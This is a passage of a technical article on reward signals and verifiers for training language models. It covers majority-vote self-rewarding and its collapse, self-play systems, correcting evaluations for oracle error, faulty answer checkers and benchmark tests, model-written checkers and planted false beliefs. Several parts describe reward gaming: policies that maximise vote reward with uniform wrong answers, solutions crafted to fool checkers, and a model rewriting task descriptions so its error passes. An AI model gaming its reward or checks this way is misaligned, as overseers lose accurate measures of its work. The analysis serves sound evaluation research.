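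Sharpening of this kind can still nearly triple the policy's accuracy, even as the share of correct rewards falls from 92 to 37 percent. A model that always gave its initial majority answer would solve 37 percent of the AIME problems, up from 13 percent. Zuo and colleagues measured a similar accuracy, 40.2 percent, after training.

But sharpening can't explain everything that happens in these runs. It predicts that final accuracy will equal the accuracy of the initial votes. On AMC, an easier contest, Zuo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model that ended more than 20 points above that level, while some runs reported by He and colleagues ended far below it. The derivation assumes that the majority answer to each problem stays fixed, which held when they trained on one problem at a time. When a model trains on many problems, learning from one changes its answers to the others,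 for better or worse.

### Collapse on large training sets

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each. At first, its accuracy on three contest benchmarks matched or exceeded that of a run that used the true answers. Later, the vote reward kept rising while the share of correct rewards and the benchmark accuracy fell. Even with the most stable settings they found, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

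The model collapsed sooner with more votes per problem. With 32 attempts it collapsed within 180 steps and with 16 within 220, while runs with eight or fewer lasted a full pass through the data. A larger vote identifies the model's most common answer more reliably, but that doesn't help if that answer is wrong.

He and colleagues compared seven models and recorded the step at which fewer than 1 percent of each model's rewards were right. With settings chosen to speed up collapse, this took between 14 and 195 steps. The formula above implies that fewer than 1 percent of the keys were right by then, so training must have replaced correct majorities with wrong ones. The reward can't prevent this, because a policy that gave the same answer to every problem would always match the majority and earn full reward.

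Models that lasted longer before collapsing also gained more from ordinary training with true answers. He and colleagues therefore recommend the collapse step as a low-compute way to choose a model. Finding that step requires an answer key, although they say it doesn't, because they define it by comparing the vote's rewards with the true ones.

Reward accuracy depended heavily on the starting model. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model already trained on reasoning examples from DeepSeek-R1, more than 80 percent of rewards were correct throughout. The share was near zero by step 200 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, which lacked that training, and by step 40 for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. He et al. attribute such differences to how well a model's initial confidence matches correctness.

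### Why small sets are safer

The size of the training set also mattered. He and colleagues trained the same 1.7-billion-parameter model for 600 steps on random subsets of the 17,000 problems. Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, but those with 512 or more collapsed. Training directly on the 40 problems of AMC 2023, as in TTRL, was stable and also improved accuracy on AIME 2024.

He and colleagues think that a small set leads the model to memorise particular answers without changing its general behaviour. After 600 steps on 32 problems, the model's KL divergence from its starting point was only about half that after training on 512. Another explanation is that training on a small set stops by itself. Once all eight attempts at a problem agree, every advantage is zero and the problem has no further effect. Each of the 32 problems came up 600 times, and the votes quickly became nearly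 unanimous. In the largest subset, of 16,384 problems, each came up about once, so training continued to include problems on which the model's attempts disagreed.

Stable votes can still be wrong. In another run, the researchers chose 32 problems on which a wrong answer had won more than 40 percent of 64 votes. After 100 steps, none of the answer keys was correct, yet accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 had improved. The model can't have learned the correct answers to the training problems from these rewards. Zhu and Kang's result with wrong answer keys suggests that it may have learned the required format instead, because rewarding that format worked at least as well as rewarding answers that matched the wrong keys.

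The same explanation may account for some of TTRL's gains. Zuo and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved from 32.7 to 73.0 percent on MATH-500. Before training, it solved 26 percent of the easiest problems and 36 percent of those of middle difficulty, so weak mathematical ability can't have been its only problem. Its solutions to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072, and training cut this to 624. Many of the early failures may have been solutions that rambled until they hit the limit. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 65.0 percent for the same untrained model in a different test set-up. From that baseline, a final score of 73 would be a gain of 8 points instead of 40.

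### Labels that improve over rounds

Yu and colleagues report that the labels a model makes for itself can become more accurate during training. Their method, EasyRL, starts with ordinary reinforcement learning on 2,000 fairly easy problems with known answers. The model then attempts 18,000 harder problems twice each. If the two answers agree, that answer becomes the label. For 30 percent of the remaining problems, the model reviews its own answers and either picks one or solves the problem again. It trains on these labels together with the known answers, then repeats the process on the problems that still have no label.

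In the first round of the smaller model's run, the two attempts agreed on only 17 percent of the problems, so about 60 percent of the labels came from the review step. EasyRL therefore does not test voting alone.

To track progress, Yu and colleagues also had the model from each round relabel the whole pool. The table compares the accuracy of those labels with the accuracy of the new labels added to the training data in each round.

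| Model | Labels | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | From the whole pool | 31.9% | 37.1% | 38.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Newly added for training | 31.9% | 24.7% | 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | From the whole pool | 41.1% | 46.0% | 46.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Newly added for training | 41.1% | 29.5% | 14.1% |

The model became better at labelling the pool. But each round left the hardest problems for the next, so the new training labels became less accurate, and by round 3 about 86 percent of them were wrong. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests still rose over the three rounds, from 37.1 to 40.3 percent for the smaller model and from 45.3 to 50.6 percent for the larger one. In a longer run of the smaller model, average accuracy levelled off at 40.4 percent in round 4 and fell to 39.5 percent in round 5.

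EasyRL differs from the runs that collapsed in several ways. It computes each round's labels before training on them, so the policy can't raise its reward by changing the vote at every step. It postpones the problems it is least certain about, and it keeps the 2,000 true answers in the training data throughout. The experiments don't show which of these differences matters most for stability.

### When the model also writes the questions

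R-Zero, a self-play system from 2025, uses the majority vote as the answer key and also to reward the copy of the model that writes the questions. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* gives this reward as $1 - 2|s - 0.5|$ minus a penalty for repetition, where $s$ is the share of answers that match the key. The question writer earns the most when exactly half of the answers match the key.

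That target favours questions on which the key is unreliable. When the winning share is 0.5, even a perfectly calibrated vote gives the right key only half the time. On questions with a wrong key, at least half of the rewards are wrong, so at most 75 percent of all rewards are right, and fewer if the vote is overconfident.

The same paper tracked R-Zero's questions during training. Their variety fell sharply in the first 50 steps, and they later became much longer. Judged against Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers, a fixed copy of Qwen3-8B-Base got more of the later questions wrong. This doesn't measure the accuracy of the majority-vote answer keys, but they probably became less accurate too.

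### Adding a few outside answers

The same paper proposes R-Few, which adds human-written examples to R-Zero. R-Few gives the question writer a few of these examples to imitate and also trains the solver on them. On nine benchmarks, Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 49.9 before training and 53.7 after R-Zero. With R-Few, it reached 55.1 using 1 percent of a 232,000-example dataset and 56.7 using 5 percent. Even 1 percent is about 2,300 examples. Not all of the gain comes from the human-written examples, because R-Few also selects questions of medium difficulty for training the solver. Removing that selection reduced its 3.4-point lead over R-Zero in mathematics by 1.9 points.

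Yu and colleagues varied the number of true answers in EasyRL more directly. The smaller model averaged 38.2 percent on the five mathematics tests with 200 true answers, 40.3 with 2,000 and 40.7 with 6,000. Ordinary training on all 20,000 true answers gave 39.5. The larger model averaged 47.4 percent with 200 and 50.6 with 2,000, but most of that difference comes from four more problems solved on AIME 2024. The first few hundred true answers seem to provide most of the benefit, although single runs on such small tests can't confirm this.

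Vote shares can help decide which questions to check against a reference answer. A check corrects rewards only if the winning answer is wrong, and then it corrects the rewards of at least the share $v$ of attempts that gave that answer. If the vote is calibrated, the winning answer is wrong with probability $1-v$, so the expected share of rewards corrected is at least $v(1-v)$. This is 0.16 for a winning share of 0.2, 0.25 for 0.5 and 0.09 for 0.9, so the best questions to check would be those on which about half of the attempts agree.

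It also matters when the true answers are bought. Once the votes are nearly unanimous on every question, vote shares no longer indicate which answer keys are doubtful. If all ten attempts at a problem give the same wrong answer, buying the true answer changes every reward from 1 to 0. Because the rewards are still equal, the advantages remain zero and the policy learns nothing from the correction.

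A proof checker is another outside check. The vote proposes an answer, and a system translates the claim that this answer is correct into a formal language and tries to prove the claim. Solutions earn a reward only if the proof succeeds. In the group of ten, the proof for 40 should fail, so all ten attempts would get 0 and there would be no harmful update. But the correct answer, 25, would also get no reward, because the vote never proposed it.

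The translation step can go wrong even if the proof checker makes no mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a system that translates answers before proving them and has a precision of 84.5 percent, so about 15 in every 100 answers it confirms are wrong.

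## When the external check is wrong

Even a perfect proof checker can give the wrong verdict if the translation into formal language is bad, and answer keys, test suites and expert graders can be wrong for other reasons. When the external check makes mistakes, measured rejection accuracy is only the share of the verifier's rejections that the check also marks as wrong. The share that are actually wrong can be higher or lower.

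### Correcting for the oracle's errors

An analyst who knows the oracle's error rates can recover the true figure. Let $a$ be the true rejection accuracy, $s$ the rate at which the oracle calls wrong solutions wrong, and $f$ the rate at which it calls correct solutions wrong. (The formulas about training used $a$ and $f$ for the verifier's error rates. Here $s$ and $f$ belong to the oracle.) The oracle confirms a rejection either because the solution is wrong and the oracle notices, or because the solution is correct and the oracle makes the same mistake as the verifier. The observed agreement $A$ is therefore

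$$A = a\,s + (1-a)\,f, \qquad\text{so}\qquad a = \frac{A-f}{s-f}.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for scores from a language model acting as judge, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same derivation. The backward correction of rewards in training has the same form as this formula.

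Suppose a verifier confidently rejects 300 solutions and the oracle confirms 255 of the rejections, or 85 percent. Separate checks have shown that the oracle calls 90 percent of wrong solutions wrong, and 10 percent of correct ones. Then $a$ = (0.85 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10), or about 94 percent. In whole numbers:

| | Oracle: wrong | Oracle: correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Really wrong** | 253 | 28 | 281 |
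| **Really correct** | 2 | 17 | 19 |
| **Total** | 255 | 45 | 300 |

Of the 45 apparent false rejections, 28 are the oracle's mistakes.

The correction costs precision, because $s$ and $f$ are estimates too. If they come from $m_1$ solutions known to be wrong and $m_0$ known to be correct, and the verifier rejected $n$ solutions, the variance of the corrected figure is approximately

$$\frac{1}{(s-f)^2}\left[\frac{A(1-A)}{n} + \frac{a^2 s(1-s)}{m_1} + \frac{(1-a)^2 f(1-f)}{m_0}\right].$$

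With 100 known solutions of each kind, the margin of error in the example is about 9 percentage points, compared with 4 for the uncorrected 85 percent. The term for $s$ is the largest because most of the rejected solutions are wrong. An analyst with a limited budget should therefore spend it on testing the oracle with wrong solutions.

The denominator, $s-f$, is Youden's index for the oracle. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the method assumes a positive denominator, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small. When the denominator is 0.2, a one-point change in the observed agreement moves the corrected figure by five points.

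### When the verifier and the oracle share a mistake

The formula assumes that the oracle errs as often on solutions the verifier rejects as on others. This assumption fails if the oracle and the verifier make a mistake for the same reason. For example, suppose the task is to count how many numbers in the list 3, 5, 5, 8 are at most 5. The answer is 3, but misreading "at most" as "less than" gives 1.

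Suppose the verifier and the oracle both misread "at most", and the oracle has no other faults. Of 1,000 solutions, 500 are correct, and 50 of those answer "at most" questions. The oracle marks these 50 as wrong, so $f$ is 0.1 and $s$ is 1. The verifier rejects the same 50 correct solutions and 50 wrong ones. The oracle confirms all 100 rejections, so the corrected rejection accuracy is (1 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.1), or 100 percent, while the true accuracy is 50 percent.

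Among the rejected solutions, the oracle calls every correct one wrong, so $f = 1$ for this group. The denominator is then zero and the formula has no solution, because an oracle that confirms every rejection provides no information about $a$. The error rates therefore have to come from the rejected solutions themselves.

Error rates measured on one model's answers may not apply to another's either. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* points out that reusing them assumes the judge treats every model's answers alike. A checker that reads one model's notation correctly may misread another's.

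### Answer checkers that reject correct answers

In mathematics, the external check is usually a program that compares a final answer with a key. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) audited a widely used one, Prime Verifier. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote four answers to each of more than 250,000 problems, and Prime Verifier marked 226,000 of the properly formatted answers wrong. Two language models then rechecked those answers against the key, and both judged 87,000 of them (38.5 percent) correct. The researchers reviewed 200 of the 87,000 by hand and disagreed with the two models on one.

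The 38 percent is a share of the 226,000 answers that the program rejected, although the paper's abstract presents it as a share of all the model's answers. Prime Verifier's rejection accuracy was therefore 61.5 percent. The correction should use $f$, the share of all correct answers that the program rejected. The model wrote about a million answers, so at most about 770,000 passed. Counting all of those as correct puts $f$ at roughly 87,000 out of 860,000, or 10 percent. It would be higher if many answers lacked the required format, because fewer would have passed.

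The assumed rate at which the checking program rejects correct answers matters little for a verifier that is nearly always right. According to an answer key, 4.2 percent of Qwen3-4B's rejections on OlympiadBench were mistaken. If the program applying that key never accepted wrong answers but rejected 10 percent of correct ones, the true figure would be 4.2/0.9, or 4.7 percent. Mistakenly using a rate of 38.5 percent instead of 10 would give 6.8 percent. A shared cause of error could have a larger effect. If the program also rejected four fifths of the correct solutions that the model rejected, perhaps because both misread unusual notation, the true figure would be 21 percent.

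The most common cause of the program's errors was natural language in the key or the answer, followed by formatting and by differences in notation, such as an interval in one and an inequality in the other. In one source of problems, CN_K12, more than half of the rejected answers were correct. The audit covered only rejected answers, so it doesn't measure how many wrong answers the program accepted.

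Xu, Li and colleagues also trained a small language model to recheck the program's rejections during reinforcement learning. For Qwen2.5-7B, this raised accuracy on a benchmark of hard-to-check answers from 58.6 to 68.7 percent, but scores on three ordinary benchmarks changed by only about a point in either direction. The researchers chose training problems where the program had wrongly rejected answers, which favoured the method.

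### Tests that demand more than the task

Unit tests can also reject correct work. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems from public software projects, and a model's patch counts as solving a problem only if it passes hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of the 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported.

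The audit found serious faults in the tests or description of 82 of the 138 problems (59.4 percent). That is 16.4 percent of the full 500, and the true share may be higher because the audit did not cover the other 362. In 49 of the 82, the tests enforced implementation details that the task left open. In one of these, the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which is not in the problem description, so a correct patch that used any other name would fail. In another 26, the tests checked for features missing from the description. The remaining 7 had miscellaneous faults.

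On a problem like the `get_annotation` one, $f$ is close to 1. The tests fail almost every correct patch, so they confirm almost every rejection by a verifier, whether or not the rejection is correct. Averaging $f$ over all 500 problems would hide this.

Because OpenAI chose problems that a strong model had failed, the audit was much more likely to find tests that are too strict than tests that are too lenient. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a later audit that found both kinds in SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI had recommended that benchmark as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after the audit. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Engineers judged 249 tasks broken (34.1 percent of the 731), and a review by software agents under human supervision put the number at 200 (27.4 percent). For 9.4 percent of all tasks, the engineers'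 most common choice of main fault was tests that let incomplete fixes pass, compared with 4.1 percent in the agents' review. Such tests lower $s$ instead of raising $f$. Both reviews covered only flagged tasks, so they can't show how many faults the filter missed.

### Checkers written by models

Human-written tests are expensive, so some self-play systems have the model write the checker as well. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests how well this works. An agent receives a task's instructions and environment and writes a program to decide whether a solution succeeds. The researchers then run the program on hidden solutions with known labels. The benchmark has 222 tasks and 4,993 solutions, of which 1,566 are valid and 3,427 are invalid. The invalid solutions include ordinary errors and deliberate attempts to fool the checker.

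All 19 models wrote checkers that were better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones. These four span the range of overall scores:

| Model | Valid solutions accepted | Invalid solutions rejected | Youden's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 94.6% | 0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% | 0.54 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.4% | 83.3% | 0.36 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1% | 89.5% | 0.11 |

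Most of GPT-6 Astra's checkers accept nearly all valid solutions, but some accept nothing, which lowers the average acceptance rate to about two thirds. In a separate batch of Astra's checkers, written under four conditions, 68 to 75 of the 222 checkers, depending on the condition, rejected every solution, valid or not. These checkers accounted for 93 to 96 percent of the false rejections, and the published averages imply that the rest accepted at least 92 percent of valid solutions. In nine other runs, each with a different model, checkers that rejected everything produced 88 to 96 percent of the false rejections.

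If the oracle were a checker that rejects everything, $s$ and $f$ would both be 1, and the verifier's rejections on that task would all appear correct. Testing the checker only on invalid solutions would not reveal the problem, because it would correctly reject them all. On tasks judged by the actions taken or the resulting state of the environment, GPT-5.6-sol's checkers accepted none of the deliberate attacks, but they also accepted only 23 percent of valid solutions.

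In one banking task, the checker rejected all nine valid solutions because they used a harmless look-up that was missing from its list of permitted tools. The agent had tried testing the checker on a solution without the look-up, but the test failed because the agent had used up its budget for running code. The agent submitted the checker anyway. Yin and colleagues traced 16 faulty checkers to unjustified conditions like this one. For eight of them, the agent's tests used only solutions that met the condition, and for the other eight, no correct solution had ever passed. The researchers chose these cases to explain failures, so they don't show how common each cause is.

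The benchmarks that supplied the tasks had faulty checkers too. Yin and colleagues dropped 45 of their initial 267 tasks because the original checkers or answer keys were defective. In 35 of those, the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passed.

### Running the model's own program

Some self-play systems avoid a separate judge by running code. The model writes a task and a program that solves it, and the program's output becomes the answer key. Running the program shows what it does, but not whether it does what the task asks. Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026) tested this in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* by fine-tuning a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, to misread "at most $n$" as "less than $n$".

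In each round, the model wrote short tasks, each with a description, a program and an input. It then tried each task eight times, seeing only the description and the input. The researchers trained it on answers that matched the answer key, using only tasks where one to seven of the eight attempts matched. They compared keys from the model's own program with keys from a program that the original model, before the planting, wrote for the same description. A control run contained no "at most" tasks.

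The researchers audited 1,302 "at most" tasks from three rounds, and the model's own program gave the misread answer on every one. The table shows how often the model answered correctly after three rounds of training, on new questions where the limit appears in the list. The first two runs started from a strongly planted misreading and the last two from a weaker one.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
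|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-play | 3% | 3% | 5% | 5% |
| Key from the model's own program | 0% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| No "at most" tasks | 2% | 2% | 4% | 4% |
| Key from the original model's program | 58% | 28% | 23% | 29% |

The design nearly guaranteed that the model's own key would fail, the researchers say, because the planting also taught the model to write programs with the error. By contrast, executing code corrected a false belief about Python itself, because the output contradicted it. Before any planting, the model said in 61 percent of its answers that Python rounds halves away from zero, so that 54.5 becomes 55. Python actually rounds halves to the nearest even number, which gives 54. Three rounds with keys from executed code cut this error to 4 percent.

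An independent key helps little if the model almost never gives the correct answer. The researchers also planted the belief that counting in "the $k$-th smallest" starts at zero, and the model gave the misread answer in 99 to 100 percent of attempts. In the first round of one run, the independent key was right on 395 of 428 such tasks, but the model's attempts almost never matched it, so only one task passed the filter. After six rounds, the model still gave the misread answer 96 percent of the time.

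Correcting the misreading of "at most" also had a side effect. In the most successful run, the model answered 88 percent of the questions correctly after six rounds. But when the limit was missing from the list, it began to include the next number above the limit, for example 17 among the prices "at most 16". Its score on those questions fell from 37 to 23 out of 50. Only 4 of the 10,924 "at most" training tasks had a list without the limit, so almost nothing in the data contradicted the new mistake. A test would have missed this mistake if it contained only questions where the old misreading led to a wrong answer.

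The researchers tried to fill the gap by asking the model for lists without the limit, but it wrote none in 2,061 tasks. It often changed the task description instead, in some cases adding that "the cap value itself does not count". An independent program that correctly follows the changed description gives the misread answer, because the description now contains the error.

This was a small experiment, with one 4-billion-parameter model, two planted beliefs and at most 466 training examples per round in these runs. The planted examples followed templates, which may have made the errors unusually uniform. The independent key came from a model that the researchers knew did not share the "at most" misreading, so the results are an upper limit on how much an independent key can help. A developer who doesn't know which errors a model has would have to hope that another model doesn't share them.

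### Proving a program against its specification

Formal verification replaces the example output with a mathematical proof. In *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025), the proposer writes a formal specification, which states what inputs a program accepts and what must be true of its output. The solver writes a program in Rust and a proof, and a tool called Verus checks that the program meets the specification for every permitted input. The solver then trains on the programs that pass.

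The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model this way, starting from 274 problems called Dafny2Verus. The table shows the percentage of problems the model solved on the first attempt, averaged over five runs. Of the three problem sets in the table, the model trained only on Dafny2Verus, and never on human-written solutions to those problems.

| Test | Prompting only | Training without new problems | Self-play | Self-play without verification |
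|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny2Verus | 24.1 | 34.5 | 65.6 | 31.8 |
| MBPP | 6.5 | 11.0 | 25.3 | 11.3 |
| HumanEval | 7.2 | 11.0 | 16.2 | 7.8 |

Without verification, the solver trained on all its programs, right or wrong, and its scores fell by about half. It then did no better than a model that trained only on verified solutions to the original problems, so inventing new problems helped only when a reliable check filtered the solutions. This ablation compares an exact check with no check, so it doesn't show how much of the gain would remain with a self-verifier or with ordinary unit tests.

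The largest improvement claimed in the abstract, 9.6-fold, comes from a different experiment, in which the model trained on the 78 MBPP problems themselves. Self-play reached 36.8 percent, compared with 3.8 percent for training without new problems. But prompting alone reached 6.5 percent, which was better than that baseline, and self-play's score was 5.7 times as high as prompting's.

A program that Verus accepts meets its specification, but one that it rejects may still be correct, because Verus can't always find or check a proof. Wilf and colleagues trained only on accepted programs, since a method that penalises rejected programs could penalise correct ones. For the same reason, a rejection by Verus is only weak evidence that a model was right to reject a program. The validator for Blocksworld plans doesn't have this problem, because it is exact for both acceptances and rejections.

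A proof also doesn't show that the specification is right. If the specification of a sorting function requires only that the list be in order afterwards, a program that deletes every item meets it, because an empty list is in order. Likewise, if a model mistakes "at most" for "less than" when writing the specification, Verus will accept programs that count the wrong numbers.

This did little harm in the self-play experiment, because the proposer's specifications did not represent what anyone wanted. A program that met a specification was correct by definition, and the researchers checked only that each specification was valid. The problem arises when a person describes a task in words and a model translates it into a specification. Someone then has to compare the specification with the request, and Verus can't do that.

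### Settling disagreements between verifier and oracle

When a verifier rejects a solution that the oracle accepts, either could be wrong. Having experts review only these disagreements can only raise the measured rejection accuracy. Each case they decide in the verifier's favour adds a correct rejection, while solutions that both the verifier and the oracle wrongly rejected are never reviewed. The review of GPT-5's apparently false rejections of olympiad proofs had this limitation. A fairer procedure has five steps.

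1. Test the oracle before using it. Yin and colleagues' audit suggests several checks: the oracle should accept a known correct solution and a second one written differently, reject a known wrong one, and give the same verdict when run again. Set aside tasks where it fails.
2. Fix the verifier's threshold, collect its confident rejections, and divide them into those the oracle confirms and those it disputes. Take all the disputed ones, or a random sample if there are too many, and a random sample of the confirmed ones.
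3. Mix the two groups and hide both verdicts. The adjudicators should reach their own judgement from the task and the solution before they see the verifier's criticism or the oracle's result. OpenAI's reviewers of SWE-bench Pro worked in a similar order, judging each task before they looked at the automated analysis.
4. Have at least two people judge each case and pass their disagreements to a third. They should record whether the verifier, the oracle or the task description was at fault. If a description has two reasonable readings, report the case separately and calculate the result both ways.
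5. Weight the two groups by their true sizes.

For the last step, let $u$ be the share of confirmed rejections that the adjudicators find really wrong, and $v$ the same share for disputed ones. Then

$$a = A\,u + (1-A)\,v.$$

Unlike the Rogan-Gladen formula, this method doesn't require separate estimates of the oracle's error rates, so it still works when the verifier and the oracle make the same mistake, unless the adjudicators make it too. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* describes a more general estimator based on the same idea, which uses a small set of human labels to correct a large set of automatic ones.

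In the example of 300 confident rejections, the oracle confirmed 255 and disputed 45. Suppose adjudicators review all 45 disputed rejections and find that 28 of the solutions are wrong. They also review 50 of the confirmed rejections and find that 48 of the solutions are wrong. The estimated accuracy of the rejections is then 0.85 × 0.96 + 0.15 × 28/45, or 91 percent. If they had reviewed only the disputed rejections and counted all the confirmed ones as correct, the estimate would have been 283 out of 300, or 94 percent, the same as the Rogan-Gladen estimate. The Rogan-Gladen formula implies only about 2 mistaken confirmations among all 255, so finding 2 in a sample of 50 suggests that the verifier and the oracle share some errors.

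Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the agreements. The Wilson interval for 48 out of 50 is 87 to 99 percent, so the true rejection accuracy could be between 83 and 93 percent. If a review of 200 agreements found the same share wrong, the range would narrow to between 88 and 93 percent.
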